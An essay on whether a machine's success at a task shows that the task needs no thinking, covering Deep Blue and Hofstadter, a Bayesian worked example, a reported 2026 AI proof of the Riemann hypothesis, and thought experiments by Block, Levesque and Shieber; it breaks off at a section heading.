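# Does a task require thinking if a machine that does not think can solve it?

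## The inference and its best-known example, computer chess

People tend to assume that a task needs thought because they think when they do it. When somebody builds a machine that does the task, few observers want to say that the machine thinks, and many conclude that the task never needed thought. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued this way about chess, the best-known case, and about arithmetic, working out what other people believe, and learning a language, and others have objected each time.

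In his 1979 book about minds, logic and self-reference, *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program made only for chess would ever be able to beat every human player. He thought some program might, but it would be a program "of general intelligence", as temperamental as a person, and it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage.

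In February 1996 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov went on to win the match, but that one game changed Hofstadter's mind. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told the New York Times, in a report that the Spokesman-Review also ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that one can bypass deep thinking in chess, as one can fly without flapping one's wings. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won a six-game rematch by 3.5 points to 2.5, which disproved the 1979 prediction.

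### How Deep Blue chose a move

The basic method goes back to *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950). Calculating perfect play is infeasible because a typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives about 10^120. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to make its first move. He proposed stopping after a few moves and scoring the positions reached. A crude score counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts the opponent's total, and adjusts for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program then works backwards from these scores. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each.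 Black will pick the reply that gives White the lowest score, so White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the move worth +1.

Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, against two for a human player, according to Schaeffer (2001) in *A Gamut of Games*. Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine with Murray Campbell, also attribute its success to a complex scoring rule, a database of grandmaster games and heavy use of search extensions, which follow some lines of play further than others. Shannon (1950), in *A Chess-Playing Machine*, describes experiments in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess masters think aloud while studying a position. One of them considered only 44 positions in all.

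### The argument in three lines

Set out as an argument, Hofstadter's change of mind is short:

1. The system solves the task.
2. The system does not think.
3. So the task does not require thinking.

The computer scientist David Gelernter stated the inference most clearly in *How Hard Is Chess*, an essay for Time magazine during the 1997 match. People cannot do arithmetic without using their minds, he wrote, yet nobody decides that a mechanical calculator has a mind. Instead, "we conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind." He thought Deep Blue showed the same about chess.

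The conclusion is about what the task requires, not about how people do it. Gelernter still held that no human being can play chess without thinking. That claim is less safe than it sounds, given how well masters play with only seconds for each move. Hofstadter, in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, denied that Deep Blue's play shows how Kasparov understands a chessboard. The argument is against any *requirement claim*, a claim that nothing can solve a task without a stated capacity. Hofstadter made such a claim in 1979 when he guessed that nothing could beat everyone at chess without general intelligence.

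Shannon wrote in 1950 that most people thought skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that played it well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they meant by the word. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who in 1957 had predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, accepted the first option. He told the New York Times in 1996 that he would call what Deep Blue does thinking, because the machine could recognize useless lines of play and drop them. In the same report, the philosopher John Searle called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk". He said that a thing must be conscious to have human intelligence, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move.

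Simon and Searle agreed about what the machine did, but they were using different words for different things, at least three of which need separate names. *Reasoning* is working through intermediate steps, each depending on earlier ones, to reach an answer. "Thinking" usually means the same in these disputes, though some writers mean more by it. *Understanding* is a grasp of what one is doing that carries over to other uses, such as explaining it or answering questions about it. Davis illustrates how much skill a machine can have without understanding. Deep Blue could generate a superb next move, but it could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?" or told anyone whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. *Consciousness* is having experiences at all. Searle found this lacking in the machine, as did Gelernter, who wrote that an object which wants nothing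 and fears nothing cannot have a mind.

The argument depends on what "thinking" means. Most people will grant that Deep Blue won without being conscious, and if so, winning at chess does not require consciousness. Davis's examples make a good case that it does not require much understanding either. But if thinking means reasoning, Deep Blue is a bad example of a machine that succeeded without thinking, even though it is the most famous one. It did little except work back from millions of scored positions to a single move, which took a great many steps, each depending on earlier ones. Neural networks that play strong chess with no search are a better example.

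"Solves the task" also needs care, because a test covers only part of a task. A *task* is the whole range of problems meant, such as playing chess well against anybody. A *test* is the finite sample of them actually given, such as six games against Kasparov. Shannon noticed that if a program always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who has beaten it once can beat it every time by repeating the moves. Somebody who had merely memorized that game would have a perfect record against the program but might be a dreadful chess player. The program's predictability is a *shortcut*, which is a feature of a test that makes it possible to get the answers right without the capacity the test was built to measure. Nobody seriously suspected Deep Blue of winning by a shortcut, but people do suspect many later machines of using one.

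### Replies from McDermott and Dennett

Most commentators in the 1990s felt that Deep Blue's procedure was too blind to count as thinking, though they were not working from a definition of thinking. Time's cover story on the 1996 match, *Can Machines Think?*, reported that many people doubted Deep Blue was a thinking machine because it relied on "brute force". It also quoted a tournament organizer who said, "You don't invite forklifts to weight-lifting competitions."

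In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) answered them within days of the rematch. He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but his reason was that it was so narrow. It could not recognize a chess piece, let alone pick one up, or chat about the game it had just won. He thought the complaint about blindness was plainly mistaken. He argued that any non-circular explanation of intelligence must build it from smaller pieces of behavior that are not intelligent. Brains presumably work this way, since no single operation of a neuron shows any intelligence. So if anyone ever builds a truly intelligent computer, its computations will look just as blind as Deep Blue's.

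In his best example, McDermott supposes that most of a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the board with 10,000 positions remembered from earlier study. The grandmaster is unaware of the comparing. The right position "just occurs" to him, and onlookers call this insight. If we program a computer to do the same, the insight seems to disappear because everybody can watch the computer plod through all 10,000 positions, even though the method and the moves are essentially the same.

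This removes one bad reason for saying that Deep Blue does not think. It gives no reason for saying that Deep Blue does, since a pocket calculator also runs on blind steps, and McDermott himself called the machine only a "little bit" intelligent. He also used an analogy with wings, writing that to say Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying that an airplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap. Hofstadter had used the same analogy the year before to make the opposite point. In his version flying stands for playing chess and flapping for thinking, whereas in McDermott's flying stands for thinking and flapping for the way humans happen to do it. The analogy doesn't help us choose between them, because each man had built his own view of thinking into it.

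In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) argued that Deep Blue does think about its moves. He rejected the view that it shows brute force can sometimes do what would otherwise take real thought, because the possibilities in chess multiply so quickly that no foreseeable machine could play well by brute force alone. Good play depends on knowing what to ignore, and Deep Blue's software held a great deal of this knowledge as rules of thumb, which a team that included a grandmaster had spent years refining. An obvious objection is that the machine merely ran the results of the team's thinking.

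The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett answered that argument in MIT Technology Review in 2007, ten years after the rematch. He granted that Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analysis in advance, but pointed out that generations of players, coaches and books had done the same for Kasparov. His larger claim was that the two contestants were not so different inside. So far as anyone knows, he wrote, Kasparov's brain is also a massively parallel search engine, one that is very good at avoiding unlikely branches. He argued that saying Kasparov uses "insight" or "intuition" means only that Kasparov does not know how the good moves come to him.

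Dennett is right that ignorance about Kasparov's brain is no evidence that it works differently from Deep Blue, but neither is it evidence that it works the same way. He granted that he might seem to be begging the question, but replied that nobody had ever described another way to do the work. His claim that there was not yet "any evidence at all" that the two methods were so different is too strong. The 44 positions from de Groot's master are some evidence, though they cover only the part of the work that a player can report. McDermott had no faith in such reports, but he still tended to think that grandmasters do not search the way Deep Blue did.

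### The AI effect

AI researchers complain more generally that people stop counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit they call the *AI effect*. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who said that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics objected that this was "not thinking". Even IBM's own list of questions and answers gave "no" as the short answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. The line is quoted in Taylor and Bringsjord (1997), *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a mailing-list exchange from the week of the rematch, where Taylor called it "ridiculous". Van Gelder suspected that the answer was public relations, since IBM would not want to look like Dr Frankenstein just after its machine had beaten the human world champion.

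Krašovec's explanation is that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they find it hard to attribute one to a machine without the other. Since they are sure the machine is not self-aware, they deny that it is intelligent. He also stresses that people say a skill takes no real intelligence only after a machine has succeeded at it.

That may be good psychology, but it does not show that the inference is wrong, because people can reach a true conclusion from a bad motive. The timing is also what one would expect if they were learning something. To claim that a task requires a capacity is to claim that nothing can do the task without it. A machine that does the task without the capacity would refute that claim, and nobody has that evidence until such a machine exists.

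Shannon's paper on programming contains a case where withdrawing the claim is plainly right. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing matches from piles, as many as they like from any one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A simple rule replaces the long foresight the game seems to require. If the number of matches in each pile is written in binary, one number under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so this is a losing position for whoever moves next. A machine that applies the rule to the results of its own possible moves plays perfectly while looking only one move ahead. (Westinghouse exhibited one at the New York World's Fair.) Someone who said that Nim demands long foresight, and stopped saying so on learning the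 rule, did not unfairly change the standard.

The suspicious case is when "thinking" changes its meaning between the prediction and the verdict. Hofstadter does fairly well by this standard. He had put his claim about chess on record in 1979 and gave it up in 1996, though he then fell back on music and literature, which he said require a soul. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster interviewed by the New York Times for the same report, wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go. The program AlphaGo met that measure in 2016, and Krašovec collects the denials that followed.

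### From chess programs to language models

By 2023 Hofstadter no longer reasoned as he had in 1996. In an interview that year, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed things that computers were not supposed to be able to do: beating Kasparov, beating the best Go players, translating, answering hard questions in ordinary language, even writing poetry. He said he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of machinery of this kind. He gave up the claim that the machine does no thinking, rather than the claim that these tasks require it.

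He had in mind the *language model*, a neural network trained to predict text, which can answer questions and carry out tasks. He was surprised that signals in such a network travel in only one direction. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output through a fixed number of processing layers, and it seems to leave little room for deliberation. Readers of the interview pointed out that a model can make more than one pass. Each pass produces one more token, a word or a piece of a word, which is added to the input for the next pass. The computation before each token is limited, but the model can keep producing text and use what it has already written.

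A model can therefore write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer, which is called *written reasoning* or chain of thought. In *hidden reasoning*, the network computes intermediate steps internally and does not write them out. A model that has to give its answer as the first word can use only hidden reasoning.

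## The logic of the argument and how far one success should change our minds

Hofstadter could respond to Deep Blue and to language models in opposite ways because a machine's surprising success conflicts with two beliefs at once. The conflict is between three claims:

1. The task requires reasoning.
2. The system does not reason.
3. The system solves the task.

The three claims cannot all be true. If the first is true, anything that solves the task reasons. So if the system solves it, the system reasons, which contradicts the second claim. Any two of the claims can be true together, but then the remaining one must be false.

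Hofstadter's 1996 argument starts from the second and third claims and concludes that the first is false. The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. One machine is enough to refute the first claim, just as one penguin is enough to refute the claim that all birds fly. Failures are not conclusive in this way, because a thousand machines that do not reason might fail at a task and the next one might still succeed.

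But other people can argue just as validly from a different pair of claims. Simon was in effect sure that chess takes thinking and that Deep Blue played it well, so he concluded that Deep Blue thinks. Someone who is sure that a task requires reasoning and that the machine does none must conclude that the machine did not really solve it, but got lucky, had seen the answers or had help. Psychologists face the same choice when a language model passes a test of inferring other people's mental states. Since all three arguments are valid, which one we should accept depends on how much reason we already had to believe each claim.

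### Two invalid arguments that resemble it

A more tempting conclusion is that a machine which does a task as well as people must do it the same way. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found this reasoning in research that uses artificial neural networks as models of the brain. In their reconstruction, researchers assume that if a model's results correlate with human behavior or brain activity, then the model does what humans do. When they find such a correlation, they conclude that their model does what humans do.

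The argument is valid, but its first premise, that a model does what people do if its results correlate with theirs, is false. Guest and Martin think that nobody explicitly believes it about anything as complex as a brain. Researchers can defend the converse, that if a model does what people do, its results will correlate with theirs. But with that premise the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It is like reasoning that if Kasparov chose this move, it is a good one, and it is a good one, so Kasparov chose it.

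Guest and Martin also noticed that researchers apply the false premise in only one direction. If correlating with people implied working as they do, a model that clearly works differently could not correlate with them. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to a person, can make a neural network label an obvious panda as a gibbon. Researchers who see this happen still accept the correlation, and usually say that the network needs different training or a better design. They count a match in the model's favor but hardly count a mismatch against it.

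Guest and Martin illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, though one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. Opening one would not show you how the other works. A match between a model and people can still be some evidence about how people do a task, and Guest and Martin accept cautious wording, such as that a model "may" be a good analogue of the human system. The strength of the evidence depends on how many other mechanisms would have produced the same match.

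The clocks also show why it is wrong to argue that if a task does not require reasoning, people do not use reasoning to do it. The digital clock proves that a timepiece does not need gears, but the mechanical clock still has them. Gelernter avoided this mistake in his essay on Deep Blue.

Philosophers call the more general idea *multiple realizability*. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, describe it as the thesis that the same mental state or process can occur in different kinds of physical system. Hilary Putnam introduced it in the 1960s, and most analytic philosophers now accept it. McGrath and Russin compare the mind to chess, which you can play on a board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. A piece is a pawn because of its starting position and legal moves, whatever it is made of.

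This makes it harder to show that a system does not reason. Reasoning is one way of solving problems, as clockwork is one way of keeping time, but reasoning may be possible in more than one material. If so, we can't conclude that a machine isn't reasoning just because it has chips instead of neurons.

The inner workings of a machine or a brain can still be evidence of whether it reasons, as McGrath and Russin argue. They imagine somebody working out the rules of chess by watching games. The pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move the same way. A chess set that used coconuts as pieces might not offer that clue, but it would be foolish to ignore it in a set that does. Similarly, researchers can look inside a neural network for signs of reasoning, even though another system might reason without showing the same signs.

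### A worked example

Logic leaves the choice open, so it helps to put numbers on the beliefs. Suppose someone starts out 80% confident that a task requires reasoning and 10% confident that a certain system reasons. Suppose also that the two beliefs are independent, so that before any test, learning whether the system reasons would not change the person's view of the task. Multiplying the probabilities then gives the prior probability of each combination. For example, the second row of the table is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

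Now suppose the system takes a test. If it is possible for the system to solve the task, its chance of passing is 0.5. If the task requires reasoning and the system does none, it cannot solve the task, but it still has a 0.02 chance of passing by luck or because the answers leaked.

| Task requires reasoning | System reasons | Prior | Chance of passing | Prior × chance | Probability after a pass |
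|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.0400 | 0.259 |
| Yes | No | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.0144 | 0.093 |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.065 |
| No | No | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.0900 | 0.583 |

The products add up to 0.1544, which is the overall chance of a pass. We apply Bayes's rule by dividing each product by that total, which gives the last column. The requirement claim is true in the first two rows, so its new probability is 0.0544 / 0.1544, or about 0.35. The system reasons in the first and third rows, so the new probability that it reasons is 0.0500 / 0.1544, or about 0.32.

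After one success, our confidence that the task requires reasoning falls from 0.8 to 0.35, and the probability that the machine reasons triples. Hofstadter's 1996 conclusion, that the task needs no reasoning and the machine does none, is now the most likely of the four possibilities, but its probability is only 0.58.

Somebody else might agree about everything except the system, and give it an even chance of reasoning. The four products then become 0.200, 0.008, 0.050 and 0.050, which add up to 0.308. The probability of the requirement claim falls only from 0.8 to 0.208 / 0.308, or about 0.68, and the probability that the system reasons rises from 0.5 to 0.250 / 0.308, or about 0.81. So two people can agree about the task, watch the same test and reasonably draw opposite conclusions. Somebody certain that the system does not reason should lower the probability of the requirement claim to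 0.14. Somebody certain that it does reason should leave it at 0.8, because a reasoner's success is no evidence about what a non-reasoner could do.

More successes would settle the matter only in part. Suppose the system keeps solving fresh problems until luck and leaks are ruled out. That eliminates the second row. The other three rows keep their original proportions of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.18, because success is equally likely under each. For the person who began at 0.1, the probability of the requirement claim becomes 0.08 / 0.28, or 0.29, and the probability that the system reasons becomes 0.10 / 0.28, or 0.36. Further successes would not change either number, but evidence about how the system works would. If it turned out not to reason, the probability of the requirement claim would fall to 0, and if it turned out to reason, that probability would return to 0.8.

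A pass is weaker evidence when the test is bad. If the chance of passing through luck or a leak were 0.2 instead of 0.02, a single pass would lower the probability of the requirement claim only to 0.65 and raise that of the other belief only to 0.18.

Two of the assumptions are doubtful. The beliefs may not be independent, since both depend on what somebody counts as reasoning. A very strict definition makes it less likely both that the system reasons and that the task requires reasoning. If the beliefs are not independent, one has to assign the four priors directly instead of multiplying.

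I worry more about the chance of 0.5 in the last row. Even if the task can be done without reasoning, this machine may not have a method for doing so. If we lower that chance to 0.1 and keep the rest of the table, a pass leaves the probability that the task requires reasoning at 0.66 and raises the probability that the machine reasons to 0.61. Someone who began as a firm skeptic about the machine should then think it more likely than not that it reasons.

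### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". But hardly anybody decided that the task had never needed thought, as Hofstadter had decided about chess after Deep Blue.

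The most famous case came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected average distribution. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the checks also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and does not exploit a loophole in the software.

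This is far from a leaky test, because a proof is too complex to guess and there was no finished one to copy. If the task had been only to say whether the hypothesis is true, a machine could have guessed with an even chance of being right, or copied the answer from almost any textbook, since mathematicians widely believed it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a 940-page manuscript by another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, but the manuscript takes a different approach and, by Masullo's own account, is far from ready.

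The arithmetic of the last example shows why so few people gave up the requirement claim. Suppose somebody was 99% sure that finding such a proof requires reasoning, gave only a 10% chance that the AI reasons, and ruled out luck or a leak. Before the proof, the probability that both claims were true was 9.9%, eleven times the 0.9% probability that both were false. After the proof, the probability of the requirement claim falls from 99% to 91%, and the probability that the AI reasons rises from 10% to 92%.

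This result is the same even though the proof was a shock. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. So the chance of success in 2026 was presumably far below 0.5. But if it was equally low in each of the cases where success was possible, it cancels out when we divide.

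Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, also makes it hard to believe that the model did no reasoning. Alpöge writes that he and Claude, at his direction, were combining two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogue of that setting. He then says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, one step required repeating a construction called a theta lift many times in a chain. To count primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, an idea that Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Choosing that length makes sense only in light of the steps before it.

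Many commentators drew the conclusion that the numbers suggest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his post about the news *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021. Aaronson used it ironically and had to add a note for readers who missed this. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) hoped that the proof would convince people who still saw AI as "just autocompleting like a spell check". Yates thinks we will remember the proof as the moment we realized that AI had overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

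Some people instead revised their view of the problem. Häggström describes a suggestion on social media that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected, and he calls this sort of reply "cope". Nate Soares, who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, granted the point but answered that finding much better AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too. A problem can be easier than people thought and still require a great deal of reasoning.

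A better version of the suggestion is that AI solves only problems of some special, easier kind. With thousands of open problems to try, a machine might solve the few that happen to suit its methods, and observers who looked only at the successes would overrate it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers looked for such a kind in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026). He said he had no good answer, but he rejected the idea that the models are good only at finding counterexamples, since they can also prove difficult statements. He thought, though, that if they were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. This explanation also fits the Riemann hypothesis poorly, because people had named it in advance as the problem to watch. Häggström quotes the mathematician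 Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet".

The remaining option is to deny that the AI solved the problem. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, comes close to this. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because it needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, as well as Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. If Alpöge had supplied all the reasoning, the machine would not have been the solver, and the three claims would be consistent again. But by Alpöge's account, some of the most surprising ideas were Claude's.

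Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, as an amazing use of "brute force" that did not carry over to much else. I don't think the use of brute force shows a lack of reasoning. A program like Lean makes trial and error far more effective because it exposes a faulty step at once, but a search that keeps the good steps and builds on them is still reasoning. The point about carrying over is more plausible, because few fields have answers that a computer can check so reliably. Marcus is also right that a proof does not establish that AI can match people at everything, since a system can reason well about prime numbers and badly about contracts.

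The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different doubt about whether the task is done. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they point out that mathematicians have historically been able to grasp, share and check proofs for themselves. Nobody has yet grasped this one. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that the number was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000.

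This complaint is reasonable, but it concerns a second task, explaining to people why the hypothesis is true. So far only the first task, establishing that it is true, is finished. Someone who reserves the word "proof" for arguments that people can follow still has no reason to think that finding this argument took no reasoning. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

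## What it means for a task to require a capacity

Hardly anybody doubts that proving the Riemann hypothesis requires reasoning, but "requires" can mean at least four things.

- A task requires reasoning *in principle* if no possible system could do it without reasoning, however large or slow the system was.
- It requires reasoning *in practice* if no system could do without it given realistic amounts of time, memory and data.
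- It requires reasoning *for people* if no human being could do the task without it.
- A single question on a test, or *item*, requires reasoning if nothing could reliably get that question right without it.

Whether multiplication requires reasoning depends on who or what is doing it and how the question is asked. A machine could multiply 4,729 by 3,816 by looking up the answer. A table of the products of all numbers from 0 to 9,999 has 100 million entries, which would fit on a phone. Multiplying four-digit numbers therefore doesn't require reasoning in principle or in practice. It does for people, because nobody can memorize 100 million products, so we have to break the problem into smaller ones. But even people may not have to do this if the question is multiple-choice. The answer must end in 4, because 9 × 6 = 54, so if only one option ends in 4, remembering that one product is enough.

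A table of answers for every pair of twenty-digit numbers would need about 10^40 entries, far more than anybody could store, so in practice a machine has to work the answer out, though in principle it could still look it up.

Whether a task requires a capacity also depends on how narrowly we describe the capacity. The school method for multiplying long numbers multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes four small products for 47 × 38. In 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a method that needs only three. It calculates 4 × 3 = 12, 7 × 8 = 56 and (4 + 7) × (3 + 8) = 121, then subtracts the first two results from the third to get 53. The answer is 1,200 + 530 + 56 = 1,786. The saving is much larger for long numbers. The new method showed that multiplication doesn't require the school method, though it may still require intermediate steps.

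If a real machine succeeds at a task without reasoning, the task does not require reasoning in principle or in practice. An imaginary machine can show only that the task does not require reasoning in principle. Neither shows whether people need to reason to do the task, as Gelernter recognized in the case of chess.

### Block's conversation machine

The most famous imaginary machine of this kind holds a conversation. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and tries to tell which is which. Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would pass without doing what we ordinarily call thinking (recounted in Shieber 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block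 worked out how such a machine would run.

People can type only so much in an hour, so an hour-long test has a huge but finite number of possible conversations. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth. It can continue for the whole hour, whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

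Block argues that not all programs owe their intelligence to their programmers, because if we gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own. But if the machine in his thought experiment makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of it. By this standard, van Gelder was right to credit Deep Blue with some thinking of its own, since its designers had never seen most of the positions it evaluated.

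In Block's chess example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so in effect they play each other. His moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess.

The obvious problem with the conversation machine is its size. Block uses an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible.

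This is a good reply to the people Block was arguing with, who defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, because a definition should hold in imaginary cases too. But it doesn't answer someone who says that conversation requires thinking in practice. Block tried to answer that claim too. He suggested limiting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, storing the conversations as a branching tree to avoid repetition, and allowing the machine to be as bored and inattentive as people are. A smaller store plus a "bag of tricks" might then be enough. He admitted, though, that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

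McDermott, who had argued after Deep Blue's victory that blind procedures can be intelligent, later objected to this sort of move. In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), he argues that the table has to be exhaustive and may not rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That seems fair, because we know that a complete table answers without thinking, but we can't say the same of tricks nobody has specified.

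### The Summation Room

In his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, Searle imagines sitting in a room with a book of instructions that tells him which Chinese characters to write in reply to the Chinese messages he receives. The people outside take him for a native speaker, though he understands no Chinese. To the objection that the whole system of man and book understands it, Searle replies that he could memorize the book and still not understand. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) challenges this argument by moving it from conversation to arithmetic, because conversation is hard to analyze when nobody knows exactly what it takes.

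In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who cannot add has to return the total of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number gives the chapter, the second the section, and so on until the last leads to an entry with the total. Levesque agrees with Searle that a person who uses this book, or has memorized it, is not adding. But Book A would need 10^200 entries. Even with about 10^100 atoms in the universe, Levesque's generous estimate, each atom would have to store 10^100 entries. A partial table would not help, because with 10^20 entries, which he considered the limit of storage technology, the chance of having the answer to a random list is 1 in 10^180.

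Book B is a pamphlet with a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for going through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that someone who memorizes it really knows how to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't realize what the marks mean.

There are books in between. Book D works on two digits at a time, so its table has 10,000 entries. Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Levesque regards both as unusual ways of adding, which treat the numbers as written in base 100 or base 10^10. The books show how memory can replace steps:

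| Book | Stored answers | Lookups for one list |
|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 600 |
| D | 10,000 | 300 |
| C | 10^20 | 20, plus some for the carries |
| A | 10^200 | 1 |

The device in Book C would give the sum of two ten-digit numbers in one lookup, and Levesque accepts that its user would not be adding. He thinks size matters, however, because nobody can build the table needed to do the same for twenty numbers.

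So anything small enough to exist has to compute these sums to get them right. Levesque also claims that the only way to compute them is to take the numbers apart, look up or work out simpler sums, and put the results together. He doesn't prove this, and there are other ways of adding. If you pour twenty measured amounts of water into a tank, the level shows the total without anyone taking a number apart. But to get all twelve digits right, you would have to measure the water to about one part in a trillion. His claim is therefore plausible for real devices that have to be exact.

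Levesque's conclusion about Chinese is less secure. He argues that if sums cannot be faked, unrestricted conversation can hardly be faked either, since it is far more complicated. That does rule out a table. But with sums we can see what the alternative to a table is and agree that it is adding, whereas with conversation we know only that the alternative is some kind of computation. Levesque concedes that we can describe only vaguely what the book for Chinese would contain. His own example of someone who adds without having heard of addition suggests that the computation need not bring understanding.

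### How long a memorized conversation could last

Shieber, a computer scientist, defends the Turing test in a similar way. He grants that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing the test does not strictly entail intelligence. But he thinks passing can come so close to proving intelligence that the difference has no practical importance.

He borrows the idea of an *interactive proof*, in which a questioner keeps asking random questions until the chance of being fooled is negligible. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to less than half of all possible prompts. The chance that it will do well on more than three quarters of k randomly chosen prompts is below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 prompts and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A long enough test could therefore all but rule out luck, but only if the prompts are a random sample of everything the machine might face,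 which a human judge's questions are not.

That leaves memorization, in which a machine looks up its replies in a table of stored conversations. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculates how long such a machine could keep up a conversation. People speak about 200 words a minute, and he counts 5 bits of information per word, or about 17 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber calculates that a memory filling the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit far smaller than an atom), would run out after 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. The answers also have to reach the judge in time, and because they can't travel faster than light, the limit falls to 27 seconds. A ball of memory with a radius of one mile and a more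 realistic density would last less than six seconds.

Given these numbers, Block's machine could not be built in practice. Nor is a language model that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up using a table of whole conversations, though it may still use memorized fragments. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument against the Turing test, and says that some other argument might still succeed.

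### What a neural network can do in one pass

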